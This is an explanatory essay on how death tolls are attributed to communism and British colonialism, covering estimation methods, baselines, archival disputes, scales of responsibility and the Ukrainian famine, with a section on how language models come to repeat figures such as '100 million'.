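# Attributing historical deaths to ideologies: how AI systems should answer

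## What is being asked when someone asks how many people an ideology killed

An ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how society works and how people should organize it. Attributing deaths to an ideology means claiming that the beliefs themselves, as distinct from the people and states that professed them, helped cause those deaths. Historians, politicians and campaigners have made such claims about communism, capitalism, colonialism, fascism and several religions, often as a single death toll.

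The most familiar total, 100 million for communism, comes mainly from *The Black Book of Communism*, which a group of historians published in Paris in November 1997. The Los Angeles Times article *‘Black Book’ Tallies Death, Fear, Repression* reported the toll that month as 85 million to 100 million lives on four continents. Stéphane Courtois, who edited the book, listed the deaths in his introduction: 65 million in China, 20 million in the Soviet Union, 2 million each in Cambodia and North Korea, 1.7 million in Africa, 1.5 million in Afghanistan, 1 million each in Eastern Europe and Vietnam, 150,000 in Latin America, and 10,000 through the international communist movement and communist parties out of power. These figures add up to 94.36 million, and Courtois called them a rough approximation.

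People now put the same question to AI systems. These rest on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to produce text of their own. Someone types "How many people did communism kill?" and expects a number. Any number given in reply carries at least four claims:

1. A certain number of people died.
2. Certain acts or policies caused their deaths.
3. The ideology was among the causes of those acts or policies.
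4. These deaths, and no others, belong in the total.

Someone can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. For example, a historian can accept that tens of millions of people starved in China and that government policy was the reason, but still doubt that Marxism explains the policy.

### What evidence can settle

How many people died is an empirical question, even when it is hard to answer. Demographers work from censuses and registers of births and deaths, historians work from camp and police records, and newly found records can narrow the range of estimates. That range is sometimes very wide. In *H. Con. Res. 58*, a November 2025 resolution against socialism, the U.S. House of Representatives put the starvation deaths of the Great Leap Forward (Mao Zedong's drive from 1958 to remake Chinese farming and industry) at between 15 million and 55 million. There is still a true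 number, and better records would bring historians closer to it. This has already happened in the Soviet case, where, according to the historian Stephen Wheatcroft, research in the state archives supported the lower of the older estimates. Where officials never registered the dead, or destroyed the registers, the uncertainty may be permanent.

Causes are harder to establish. An execution has an obvious cause, but most of the deaths in communist totals were not executions. The historian Stephen Kotkin estimates that 65 million people died prematurely under communist regimes, most of them from starvation. To say that a grain policy killed a particular villager is to make the counterfactual claim that the villager would have lived under a different policy, given the same weather and harvest. Historians have plenty of relevant evidence, including rainfall, harvest figures, delivery quotas, when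 officials learned of the hunger and what they did next, and what happened in neighbouring districts with different quotas. This evidence can make one answer far more probable than another, but historians cannot observe what would have happened under a different policy, so even perfect records would leave room for disagreement.

Even if historians agreed on the deaths and the policies behind them, they could still disagree about whether communist ideas led to those policies, or whether civil war, an autocratic political tradition or one man's cruelty mattered more. The useful evidence here is what officials wrote to each other in private, which of their comrades held the same beliefs but opposed the policy, and how governments with other beliefs behaved in similar circumstances. The political scientist Alex Bellamy, for instance, counted 38 episodes since 1945 in which non-democratic states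 carried out mass killings outside war, and communist governments were responsible for 14 of them. That suggests a link, but the count means little without knowing what share of the world's non-democratic states was communist, and the other 24 episodes need some other explanation. More research of this sort can shift a careful reader's view somewhat, but part of the disagreement is about what it takes for a set of beliefs to count as a cause at all, which historical evidence can't settle.

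Evidence matters least for the fourth claim, since people can agree on the facts of a war and still disagree about which ideology, if any, to blame for its deaths. During the Cold War, the historian Robert Conquest prepared a study of the human toll of Soviet communism for a US Senate subcommittee. He concluded that the Soviet authorities had executed or otherwise killed well over 20 million people, and he thought the real figure might be 50 percent higher. He left out the civil war that followed the revolution, in which he estimated that fighting, executions, typhus and famine killed 9 million people. The senator who introduced the study accepted that estimate but said those deaths belonged in the total. Some socialist writers instead blame capitalism for the whole war, arguing that capitalist governments armed the anti-Bolshevik armies and sent troops of their own.

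An inclusion rule, a stated test for which events, deaths and perpetrators enter a count, would help. It lets readers see where the author made a choice and check whether the author applied it consistently across countries, though it doesn't make the author right. Published totals for communist regimes range from 10 to 20 million at the low end to 148 million at the high end, and much of that spread comes from definitions. Even the lowest totals are an enormous number of people, so a model would be wrong to respond to the uncertainty by sounding unsure whether communist governments killed on a vast scale.

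"Did capitalism kill more?" adds a fifth claim, that one total exceeds another when both are counted by the same rules. The totals people cite rarely are. One socialist reckoning reaches about 158 million for capitalism by counting the dead of wars from 1914 to 1992, including the Second World War. Noam Chomsky, using work by the economist Amartya Sen, attributed more than 100 million deaths by 1979 to democratic capitalist India alone, by counting the deaths India would have avoided with China's lower death rate. Courtois reached 94 million for communism by counting deaths from executions, camps, deportations and famines. Comparing 158 million with 94 million doesn't show which system was deadlier, because the two figures count largely different kinds of deaths.

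A common rule also has to specify the unit of comparison. Courtois's total for communism is far larger than his 25 million for Nazism. But the Nazis held power for twelve years, and eighty years passed between the Russian Revolution and the *Black Book*. Per year, his figures come to about 2.1 million deaths for Nazism and 1.2 million for communism. Dividing again by the number of people under each kind of rule would widen that gap, because communist states at their height governed about a third of humanity. None of these units is the correct one. Evidence can still settle much of the fifth claim, because the comparison has an answer if one ideology's toll is larger under every rule that both sides of the dispute would accept.

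### Idea, movement, regime, leader, policy

The word "communism" in the question can mean at least five things, and a death attributable to one is not necessarily attributable to the others.

An idea is something people can believe without acting on it. Thomas More described a society without private property in *Utopia* in 1516, four centuries before any state killed in the name of communism. A movement is a group of people who organise around an idea. Courtois ascribed the 10,000 deaths in the last line of his list to the international movement and to parties out of power. A regime controls a state, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. A policy is a course of action with specific orders and dates, such as the Soviet deportation of some 2 million supposedly rich peasants between 1930 and 1932.

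The total can depend heavily on what a leader is believed to have known. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel first put the victims of communist governments at about 110 million. He left out the Chinese famine because he believed that Mao had been misled about it and had changed course when he found out. Rummel then read a biography of Mao that persuaded him otherwise. He added its estimate of 38 million famine deaths, nearly twice the number Courtois gave for the entire Soviet Union, which brought his total to 148 million.

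In *Crimes against humanity under communist regimes*, a research review for a Swedish public agency, Karlsson and Schoenhals (2008) reject the phrase "crimes of communism" because, they argue, ideologies are systems of ideas and cannot commit crimes on their own. But they also argue that communist ideology made crimes seem understandable, necessary and even good to large parts of a population, and later helped people excuse them. They ask whether the process that led to the crimes began with Marx, with the remoulding of Marxism in Russia, with Lenin's seizure of power in November 1917, or with Stalin, and call this a problem "that cannot be solved once and for all". These starting points correspond roughly to an idea, a movement, a regime and a leader, so choosing one also means choosing whom or what to blame.

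Political texts tend to combine the five. In its resolution, the House of Representatives said that socialist ideology "necessitates a concentration of power", that socialism had led to the killing of over 100 million people, and that "socialist ideologues" from Lenin to Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela had committed many of history's greatest crimes. It also cited the Great Leap Forward and the expropriations in Cuba, and denounced socialism "in all its forms". That denunciation covers parties that have governed without camps or famines. Even an exact death toll is not evidence against those parties until someone shows that the idea they share with Stalin caused the deaths. Writers on the left make the same unsupported inference about capitalism when they blame it for the deaths of the Second World War because the fascist states protected private property.

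### How a language model comes to its answer

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through it (books, newspapers, websites, forum posts) and adjust the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. The model will then continue the phrase "communism killed an estimated" with the kind of text that usually follows it. Nobody marks which sentences are true at this stage. In a second stage, developers turn the model into an assistant. Human raters, or other models standing in for them, compare alternative answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Some developers also write down principles, such as that the assistant should be fair on disputed political questions, and train the model to follow them. This stage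 strongly affects tone and framing, but it is a weaker check on the death toll, because a rater who has always heard "100 million" will probably find that answer natural.

Language models are vulnerable to repetition. A thousand pages that copy one estimate provide no more evidence than the original, but each one trains a model to predict that figure. Developers can filter out exact copies, but they have a much harder time with a figure that a thousand people have restated in their own words. A model that searches the web before answering has the same problem, because the search may well return ten pages that all took their figure from one source.

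The figure of 100 million is a good example. *A Century-Old Crime Against Humanity*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2017), includes a "body count" that matches Courtois's in the *Black Book* (1997) country by country, except that 1.7 million for Africa has become 2 million. It includes a million for Vietnam, although Jean-Louis Margolin, who wrote the *Black Book*'s chapter on that country, protested in 1997 that he had never mentioned a million deaths there. The White House (2020) commemorated "more than 100 million lives". President Donald Trump's proclamation of Anti-Communism Week, printed in the Federal Register (2025), did the same, and two weeks later the House wrote "over 100,000,000"; neither text gives a source. The campaign group Victims of Communism, in *An evil, anti-human ideology*, supported the proclamation by citing the *Black Book* as scholarship. The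 100 million was originally the top of a range, but is now given as a minimum. Courtois's own figures add up to 94.4 million, and the 5.6 million added by rounding up is more than he gave for any country except China and the Soviet Union.

### Why the answer matters

Someone who asks an AI assistant how many people an ideology killed usually gets one answer, and the same system gives much the same answer to a very large number of other people. Readers can compare historians who lean in different directions, but a model leans the same way every time. It also repeats its framing habits, such as giving a single figure or a range, writing "communism killed" or "died under communist governments", or adding a comparison with capitalism that the user did not ask for. Answers of this type have already caused public disputes, as when Google's Gemini would not say whether Elon Musk or Hitler had done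 more harm, or when xAI's Grok judged which political side commits more violence. Developers also cannot simply test a model's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right, on death tolls that nobody will ever know exactly.

Politicians also use the totals every day. Trump's 2025 proclamation moved from the 100 million dead to "new voices" that repeat "old lies" in the language of "democratic socialism". The House passed its resolution on 21 November 2025 by 285 votes to 98, with 86 Democrats in favour, according to the office of Rep. Malliotakis in *Dozens of House Dems Join GOP to Denounce Socialism* (2025). The vote came shortly before Zohran Mamdani, a self-described democratic socialist and New York's mayor-elect, arrived in Washington to meet the president. Trump proclaimed the week again on 3 November 2026, in the White House's *Anti-Communism Week,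 2026* (2026). María Elvira Salazar, the Florida Republican who introduced the House resolution, has also sponsored a bill to make the observance permanent. According to the Eastern Mirror, an Indian newspaper, the bill lists among its findings that communist regimes have taken more than 100 million lives, and Salazar wants the week to teach young people about the deadly consequences of communist ideology.

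## How historical death tolls are estimated

Historians and demographers calculate death tolls in two ways. They count records of individual deaths, such as execution orders and camp registers, or they use population data to estimate how many more people died than would have died in ordinary times. The largest totals for communism and colonialism depend mostly on population data, because governments often recorded executions but rarely recorded deaths from starvation.

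A count of records is usually a minimum, because it leaves out unrecorded deaths. Where several incomplete lists exist, statisticians can estimate how many victims all of them missed. Suppose a church has the names of 1,000 people who died in a war, a human rights group has 800 names, and 400 names are on both lists. The church's list includes half of the names on the group's list, so it probably includes about half of all the victims, which puts the total near 2,000. This only works if being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Gaddy and Gargiulo (2025), in *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, cite studies of the Bosnian war and of Indonesia's occupation of East Timor that used this method.

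### Excess deaths and the baseline

Excess deaths are the deaths in a period minus the deaths that would have happened anyway:

> excess deaths = observed deaths − (baseline death rate × population × years)

The baseline is the death rate that a researcher assumes would have occurred without the event. Nobody can observe this rate, so researchers usually estimate it from the years before or after the event, or from another country.

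In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, 4.4 million die during four years of upheaval. At a baseline of 20 deaths per thousand people a year, 4 million would have died anyway, which leaves 400,000 excess deaths. At 18 per thousand, 3.6 million would have died anyway, which leaves 800,000. Lowering the baseline by a tenth doubles the estimated toll, even though the total number of deaths is the same.

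The effect is this large because the upheaval raised the death rate only from 20 to 22 per thousand. If 16 million people had died in those four years, the same change of baseline would have raised the estimated toll from 12 million to 12.4 million. Estimates for short, severe disasters are therefore much less sensitive to the baseline than estimates for decades of moderately high mortality.

### Missing births

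Where nobody registered deaths reliably, researchers often compare population totals from before and after a crisis. Suppose a country would have had 52 million people at the end of a four-year crisis, but census takers find only 51 million. The missing million can include children who were never born as well as people who died. If couples had 600,000 fewer children than usual, and nobody moved in or out, then the other 400,000 are people who died.

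Births nearly always fall during a famine. Some are delayed by a few years, and others never happen. Both leave a gap in the next census, and two census totals alone can't show how much of the gap is deaths. In 1934, for instance, the Soviet Communist Party's congress predicted a population of 180 million by 1937, but that year's census counted 162 million. The shortfall of 18 million includes people who died, children who were never born and any error in the forecast. The demographers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver accused Robert Conquest and other Cold War historians of confusing such deficits with deaths. They also pointed out that the 1939 census recorded many Ukrainians as Russians, so subtracting one count of Ukrainians from another wrongly includes them among the dead.

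Some authors have deliberately included population growth that never happened. According to Gaddy and Gargiulo, Mark Twain claimed in 1905 that King Leopold II of Belgium had killed 10 million people in the Congo, based on the fall in population. Twain said the number would be 15 million if it included the growth that Leopold's rule had prevented. Missing births can be a real harm, but they should be counted separately from deaths.

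Subtracting population totals has other problems. Some rankings still list a rebellion in eighth-century China as the deadliest war in history relative to world population, because the registered population fell by about 70 percent. But much of that fall happened because the war had ruined the tax offices that did the counting. Gaddy and Gargiulo also tested the method on the 1918 influenza pandemic in British India. When they varied the census coverage, growth rates, births and migration within plausible limits, the estimated toll ranged from 39.4 million to below zero. For eight crises where better methods were available, they found that the subtraction estimates were often too high or too low by a factor of two or three.

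### The Soviet archives

During the Cold War, Western historians had no access to Soviet police files, so they worked from published population figures and the testimony of émigrés and former prisoners. Several concluded that Stalin's government had killed 20 million people or more.

Researchers gained access to the archives around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials had recorded 799,455 executions between 1921 and 1953, 681,692 of them in 1937 and 1938. They had also recorded roughly 1.5 to 1.7 million deaths in the Gulag labour camps, about 390,000 among the supposedly rich peasants whom the state deported in the early 1930s, and up to 400,000 among people it deported in the 1940s. Together these come to about 3.3 million deaths.

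The largest omission from these categories is famine, which killed at least 5.5 million people in 1932 and 1933. The writer Anne Applebaum notes that camps commonly released dying prisoners, so their deaths did not count as camp deaths. The historian Robert Gellately argues that officials probably did not count suspects who died under torture before sentencing among the executed. The archival series also differ from each other. One gives 1,053,829 Gulag deaths, but it begins in 1934 and leaves out the labour colonies.

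Historians still dispute how much these gaps matter. Stephen Wheatcroft, who like the historian J. Arch Getty supports the lower estimates, has complained of colleagues who "hang on to their old Sovietological methods". Conquest lowered his figure, but in 2007 he still wrote of at least 15 million dead. Golfo Alexopoulos, a historian at the University of South Florida, thinks at least 6 million people died as a result of their time in the Gulag, though other specialists object that the evidence is indirect. The archives are clearly the better source for executions, because they were secret internal records that the police needed for their own administration. A former prisoner could describe one camp in detail without knowing how many people had died in the others. The archives are much weaker on prisoners who died soon after release, and the true number of those deaths could well be higher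 than the official one.

Most of the gap between 3.3 million and the 20 million that Stéphane Courtois gives for the Soviet Union in the *Black Book* comes from famine deaths, not from this dispute. Courtois counted 5 million deaths in the 1921–22 famine and 6 million in the 1932–33 famine. Adding these to the archival deaths gives about 14 million. Killings during the civil war and the famine of 1946–47 might add another 2 million. The remaining 4 million or so depend on the archives having missed deaths on a very large scale.

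### The Great Leap Forward

Almost all the deaths in the Great Leap Forward were famine deaths, so the estimates depend on population data and a baseline. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 million to 32.5 million. At the low end, Yao Shujie used a version of the subtraction method, projecting China's population from each year to the next and adding up the shortfalls. Intermediate estimates came from Peng Xizhe and from Basil Ashton and colleagues, who corrected official population statistics for unregistered births and deaths. Cao Shuji got 32.5 million from gazetteers, the official local histories that Chinese counties compile.

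Two later books give higher figures. The journalist Yang Jisheng used provincial archives and interviews to arrive at 35 million, according to ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*. The historian Frank Dikötter's figure is at least 45 million. Ó Gráda says Dikötter started from Cao's 32.5 million and raised it by about half, because reports in the party archives recorded more deaths than the gazetteers. (A full 50 percent would make it nearly 49 million.) The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Tombstone*, a review in the London Review of Books, calls Dikötter's estimate 10 million higher than those of most experts but "not preposterous".

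Ó Gráda is less generous, mainly about the baseline. The archives don't separate famine deaths from ordinary ones, so Dikötter had to assume a normal death rate, and chose 10 per thousand a year. Ó Gráda puts the rate shortly after the 1949 revolution at about 25 per thousand and finds it very unlikely that the Communists had cut it to 10 in less than a decade. He points out that such a drop would have saved more than 30 million lives before the famine began. Anyone who accepts the low baseline must also credit Mao's government with saving those lives. China had roughly 650 million people, so over three years each additional death per thousand in the baseline lowers the toll by about 2 million. A baseline of 15 would therefore lower it by around 10 million, which is most of the difference between Dikötter's estimate and Cao's.

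Some writers reject the whole range of estimates. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?* argues that the official Chinese data are too inconsistent to prove a massive death toll. The data are poor, but poor registration can undercount deaths as easily as overcount them. Others have suggested that the missing villagers had simply moved to the cities without registering there, which Gaddy and Gargiulo find unconvincing. In the local gazetteers that Cao collected from Anhui, the province with the highest proportionate losses, the death rate rose by 260 percent in the towns and almost eightfold in the countryside. The rural increase is too large to be explained by any reasonable choice of baseline. Whether 20 million or 40 million people died remains uncertain, but the evidence leaves no real doubt that there was a catastrophe.

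### British India

The estimates for British India depend far more on the baseline. In *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, Sullivan and Hickel (2023) compared death rates that demographers reconstructed from the colonial censuses with two baselines, India's own rate in the 1880s and England's average rate in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

| Period | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Excess deaths, baseline of 37.2 (India, 1880s) | Excess deaths, baseline of 27.18 (early modern England) |
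|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–90 | 37.2 | none, by definition | 27 million |
| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 21 million | 49 million |
| 1901–10 | 39.9 | 8 million | 37 million |
| 1911–20 | 44.2 | 21 million | 52 million |
| Total | | 50 million | 165 million |

The observed deaths are the same in both columns. Sullivan and Hickel call the 50 million figure conservative because by the 1880s India had been under British rule for generations and its death rate was already high. They justify the English baseline with work by the economic historian Robert Allen, who used wages to argue that living standards in India around 1600 may have matched those in parts of Western Europe.

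The two authors also wrote a popular version for Al Jazeera, *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*. Its headline figure of 100 million lies between the two totals and comes from neither baseline. Other writers have repeated the higher total without giving a baseline. Physics Today's *Revisiting science and colonialism*, for example, states that India "experienced 165 million excess deaths" under British rule. A language model trained on sentences like this one learns the number without the assumption that produced it.

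The economic historian Tirthankar Roy, in *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines*, disputes both the evidence for the baseline and the explanation of the deaths. Almost all of Allen's wage data come from northern India, and Roy considers them unreliable because the historians who compiled them recorded too little about who earned the wages and for what work. Employers had once hired whole families or paid by the job, but by 1900 they more often paid individuals by the day, so wages could appear to fall when living standards hadn't. Roy also thinks nobody can show that famines became more frequent under the British, because the earlier evidence comes from travellers' accounts and from chronicles that kings paid for.

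On the cause of the deaths, Roy points out that the great famines of the late nineteenth century struck the dry Deccan plateau, although Britain also ruled much of the north. Rainfall in 1877 was 30 percent below normal. Severe dryland famines stopped after 1900, while Britain still ruled, and Roy credits railways, relief codes and better water supplies.

Sullivan and Hickel had answered an earlier version of these objections in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, on Hickel's website. They argued that Roy disputed the cause of the deaths but not the number, and that he had mistaken a claim about mortality across India for one about the Deccan famines. By their figures, the death rate in the north rose from 41.2 per thousand in the 1890s to 47.6 in the next decade, and was higher than in the south. Tamoghna Halder made a similar complaint in *Colonialism and the Indian Famines*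 (2023), on the blog Developing Economics, calling Roy's article shadow boxing.

They are right that droughts in the Deccan can't account for all 50 million deaths. But in *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023), Roy's next reply, also on Developing Economics, Roy notes that demographers disagree about how fast India's population grew before colonial rule, though they agree that growth was close to zero. If so, deaths must have roughly matched births, and Roy infers that the death rate was high. That is a serious problem for the 165 million estimate, which holds only if precolonial India's death rate was as low as England's. Even if wages in the two countries were similar, their death rates could have differed because of climate and disease.

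The lower total has a different problem because its last decade includes the influenza pandemic of 1918. Sullivan and Hickel cite an estimate of some 20 million deaths from it, nearly as many as the 21 million excess deaths in that row of the table. They follow the historian Mike Davis in blaming the pandemic's severity in India on hunger caused by British grain requisitions. A reader who doesn't accept this would cut the 50 million to about 30 million. Tumbe (2020), in *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India*, treats 1817 to 1920 as an exceptional era of cholera, plague and influenza, after which mortality steadily fell. So the lower total is reasonable evidence that death rates in India rose after the 1880s, by enough to account for tens of millions of extra deaths. The higher total compares India with early modern England, and would be the toll of British rule only if India without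 the British would have had English death rates.

### Where the 100 million comes from

Courtois's 94.36 million is a sum of country estimates, each with its own methods and gaps, and China and the Soviet Union account for 85 million of it. His 65 million for China is higher than any published estimate for the Great Leap famine, so it must also include many millions of deaths from other causes, such as executions and labour camps. Replacing the lowest specialist estimate of the famine with Dikötter's raises the total for communism by 27 million, nearly three times Courtois's combined figure for all countries other than China and the Soviet Union.

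Nicolas Werth, who wrote the *Black Book*'s chapter on the Soviet Union, and Jean-Louis Margolin, who wrote the one on China, objected publicly within weeks of publication. They said that Courtois's range, which they gave as 65 to 93 million, was unjustified and unclear, and Margolin compared Courtois to a prosecutor collecting charges against communism as a whole. Their objection carries particular weight because between them they had researched the two countries that make up nine-tenths of the total. A third co-author, Andrzej Paczkowski, partly accepted the criticism that Courtois had sought the highest possible number, and wrote that the book equated people who were shot with people who starved.

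The other published totals for communist regimes, from 10 to 20 million up to 148 million, differ partly for the same reason. The Great Leap famine and the Soviet famine of 1932–33, at 18 million and 5.5 million deaths, add up to 23.5 million before any executions or deaths in camps are counted. An author can therefore reach a total below 20 million only by leaving out most famine deaths. Some scholars make this choice of definition explicitly. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino, for example, defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Rudolph Rummel also made a choice of definition when he added the Chinese famine, which took his total to 148 million.

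Other differences come from the data. Even historians who count the same events disagree about how many people died. Estimates of Gulag deaths range from 1.7 million to 6 million, and estimates for the Chinese famine can differ by more than 20 million. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff points out that Rummel and others who compile worldwide figures depend on selective data from country experts, and that they don't need precise totals because they are looking for patterns across many countries. Rummel held that the exact numbers were in dispute but the order of magnitude was not.

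## When a death counts as a killing

Two demographers can agree on how many people died in a famine and still disagree about whether the government killed them. People use the word "killed" for very different ways that governments cause deaths, from signing execution orders to failing to send food. A scale of responsibility sorts deaths by what officials did and what they knew. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 has examples of every level. The numbers in the table come from *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* by the economist Michael Ellman (2007), who calls his estimates of lives lost crude.

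| Level | What officials did | Example from the Soviet famine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered killing | Ordered people's deaths or carried them out | More than 11,000 death sentences under a 1932 decree on the theft of state and collective-farm property, though officials carried out fewer |
| Lethal conditions knowingly imposed | Put people in conditions that they knew would kill many of them | Turning back peasants who fled the famine areas, at a cost of perhaps 150,000 lives |
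| Reckless policy | Continued a policy despite clear signs that it could kill on a large scale | Keeping grain quotas high after the poor harvest of 1931, despite reports of starvation |
| Failure to relieve | Could have helped, but did not | Refusing to import grain or accept foreign aid, at a cost of perhaps 1.5 million lives |
| Deaths that merely occurred | Had no realistic way to prevent the deaths | Deaths from old age and ordinary disease |

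The estimates overlap because imported grain might have saved some of the people the police turned back. The levels also apply to decisions, and a single famine usually involves many. A grain quota can begin as a reckless policy and become a lethal condition knowingly imposed once officials learn that people are starving and keep collecting the grain.

The lawyer David Marcus (2003), in *Famine Crimes in International Law*, proposed a similar scale for famines. The least culpable governments are too incompetent or corrupt to cope with a drought. Next are governments that could respond but are indifferent. Worse are those that recklessly continue policies they have learned are causing starvation, and the worst deliberately use hunger to exterminate people. Marcus would treat only reckless and deliberate conduct as criminal. A death toll that followed this rule would leave out every death caused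 only by a government's failure to provide relief.

### Genocide, democide and mass killing

Scholars have three main terms for killing by governments on a large scale, and each has a different test.

The United Nations adopted a legal definition of genocide in a 1948 convention. The perpetrator must intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The definition doesn't cover political groups or economic classes. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who invented the word, had defined it more broadly in 1944. *Towards a Social Theory of Genocidal Starvation* (de Waal, 2025) recounts that his original definition was a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life, including its institutions, language and economy.

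Rudolph Rummel coined "democide" for murder by a government, whoever the victims are. He included deaths through reckless disregard for life, and famines that a government created and then ignored or knowingly made worse. Mass killing, as Valentino defines it in *Final Solutions*, also covers victims of any kind, but it requires at least 50,000 intentional deaths. Valentino studied eight cases in detail, and by Stanton's count in a review of the book, only three meet the legal definition of genocide.

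The same two famines come out differently under each term:

| Term | Ukraine, 1932–33 | Great Leap Forward |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide (UN Convention) | Disputed: Ukrainians are a protected group, but a court would need proof of intent to destroy them | Very hard to argue, because deaths did not follow ethnic lines |
| Democide | Yes, if the government created the famine and then ignored or worsened it | No, according to Rummel before 2005; yes, according to Rummel afterwards |
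| Mass killing | Large enough many times over, but only if the deaths were intentional | Large enough many times over, but only if the deaths were intentional |

### Rummel's revision

A judgement about blame can change a death toll by tens of millions. Rummel raised his total for communism from about 110 million to about 148 million when he changed his mind about Mao. In a statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005), he described the errors he had once thought caused the Great Leap famine. Commune managers exaggerated their harvests for fear of missing their quotas. Senior officials believed the reports and thought they could safely export the surplus. When investigators from Beijing found mass starvation, the party stopped exporting food and began to import it. On this account, Mao's policies caused the famine, but the deaths were not murder.

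The biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday convinced Rummel that Mao had known about the famine from the beginning and had not cared. In their account, Mao tried to take more food from the peasants, until a meeting of 7,000 party officials overruled him. Rummel now called the famine intentional and accepted their figure of 38 million deaths.

He had already estimated that 27 million people died in the famine, but had declined to call it murder. So he added roughly 27 million of the 38 million because he changed his mind about blame, and the other 11 million because he accepted a higher estimate, which is above the range that specialist demographers give.

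The revision also changed which government ranked first in Rummel's count. *Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994) had given the Soviet Union the largest toll, at 61.9 million. Relying on one biography's account of what Mao knew, Rummel raised his figure for the Chinese Communists from about 39 million to about 77 million and concluded that Mao had been worse than Stalin.

Rummel's reasoning also has a gap, because evidence that a ruler didn't care whether peasants starved doesn't show that the ruler intended the famine. Rummel didn't need to show intent, since his definition of democide includes reckless disregard for life. Someone who counts only intentional killings does need to, and can't simply use his figure of 148 million. Rummel did at least reconsider other kinds of regimes, and he raised his world total again after studying King Leopold's rule in the Congo.

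### The dispute over Ukraine

In *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), Robert Conquest argued that Stalin had organised the famine of 1932–33 as a conscious act of genocide against the Ukrainian people. J. Arch Getty, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, called this thesis controversial. Lemkin had said much the same in a 1953 lecture, describing starvation as the weapon the Soviet state used against Ukraine's peasants while it arrested or killed the country's intellectuals and clergy.

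In *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), two historians of the Soviet economy, make the best-known case that Stalin did not starve the peasants deliberately. They report finding no direct or indirect evidence that he set out to do so. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, cut the grain quota for Ukraine's peasants in stages from 5.83 million tons to 3.77 million. Between February and July 1933 it issued at least 35 secret decisions to send small amounts of food to the countryside, mainly to Ukraine and the North Caucasus. Stalin's closest associates treated the hunger as an evil to reduce in their secret letters to him, although they blamed the peasants for it. Davies and Wheatcroft still hold Stalin guilty of "a crime of omission", because he made no effort to obtain grain from abroad.

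By 2003 Conquest's position was not far from theirs. He wrote to them that he did not believe Stalin had "purposely inflicted" the famine. He thought Stalin could have prevented it but put other Soviet interests ahead of feeding the starving, "thus consciously abetting it".

Ellman thinks Davies and Wheatcroft define intent too narrowly, since on their definition an official intends a death only if killing is the whole purpose of the act. English judges took a wider view in a 1985 murder case, holding that a jury may infer intent if death was a natural consequence of the defendant's act and the defendant foresaw it. The Soviet government exported 1.8 million tonnes of grain in 1932–33, enough to feed more than 5 million people for a year, and prevented starving peasants from leaving. Ellman finds it hard to believe that Stalin, who ruled a peasant country with a long history of famine, did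 not foresee the result, and he therefore considers mass murder a fair description.

Ellman would, however, acquit Stalin of genocide, or return the Scottish verdict of "not proven". The ban on leaving applied only to mainly Ukrainian areas, but police there seem to have turned back people of every nationality. The government was suspicious of Ukrainians, but it also reduced their quotas and sent some grain. Ellman notes that some scholars prefer a looser test, which requires only that a ruler knew or should have known that a policy would destroy part of a group. Stalin would be guilty under that test, but anyone who applies it to him would also have to count the Atlantic slave trade, the atomic bombing of Nagasaki and the 1990s sanctions against Iraq as genocides.

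### What the death rates show

The documents don't show whether the government treated Ukrainians worse than other peasants, but the pattern of deaths might. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, assembled figures on deaths, harvests and grain collections for 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. The Soviet state kept no systematic record of deaths by ethnicity. The three economists therefore compared each province's death rate with the share of Ukrainians in its population before the famine. In simplified form, their model is:

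> deaths per 1,000 people next year = β × (Ukrainian share × famine) + γ × (grain per person × famine) + other factors

The famine variable is 1 for the harvest year 1932 and 0 for every other year. A positive β means the famine raised death rates more in provinces with more Ukrainians, and a negative γ means it raised them more where the harvest was poorer. The other factors include how urban each province was, permanent differences between provinces, and changes that affected all provinces in the same year.

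They found a large positive β, meaning that a province whose people were all Ukrainian would have had 51 more famine deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians but the same weather and level of urbanisation. Poorer harvests were not associated with more deaths. The link with Ukrainian population also appears in Russia and Belarus, and between districts of the same province. It does not appear for other ethnic minorities or in the Russian famine of 1892, so something about Ukrainian farming or village life is unlikely to explain it.

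Grain collection accounts for much of the difference. The state took a share of the harvest that was 18 percentage points larger in a wholly Ukrainian province than in one with no Ukrainians. To estimate how many deaths the bias caused, Markevich and colleagues set the bias parameter, β, to zero and ran the model again. In that run, famine deaths fell by 92 percent in Ukraine, from 1.51 million to 0.12 million, and by 77 percent across all three republics. Unequal grain collection alone explained 57 percent of the deaths in Ukraine.

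The 92 percent is a share of only the 1.51 million famine deaths that the model predicts for Ukraine, but demographers put the actual number at 2.6 million to 3.9 million. The model doesn't identify what caused the rest. The study also leaves out Kazakhstan, where 1 million to 1.5 million people died, because there are no reliable records of deaths there. And since the model removes anything that affected every province in the same year, it can't measure the effect of a nationwide shortage.

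To deal with that last problem, Markevich and colleagues also estimated how much food there was. Ukraine's 1932 harvest came to 0.79 kilograms of grain per person per day, against an estimated need of 0.778, a surplus of less than 2 percent before any deduction for seed or for grain lost in transport and storage. But their estimate of need is generous, and people also had potatoes and milk. The calculation makes it likely that Ukraine could have avoided mass starvation if the state had taken no grain out of it, though it doesn't show that food was plentiful. Research by Naumenko, summarised in Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine*, found that weather does not explain the drop in Ukraine's harvest, and that districts that were more collectivised had higher death rates.

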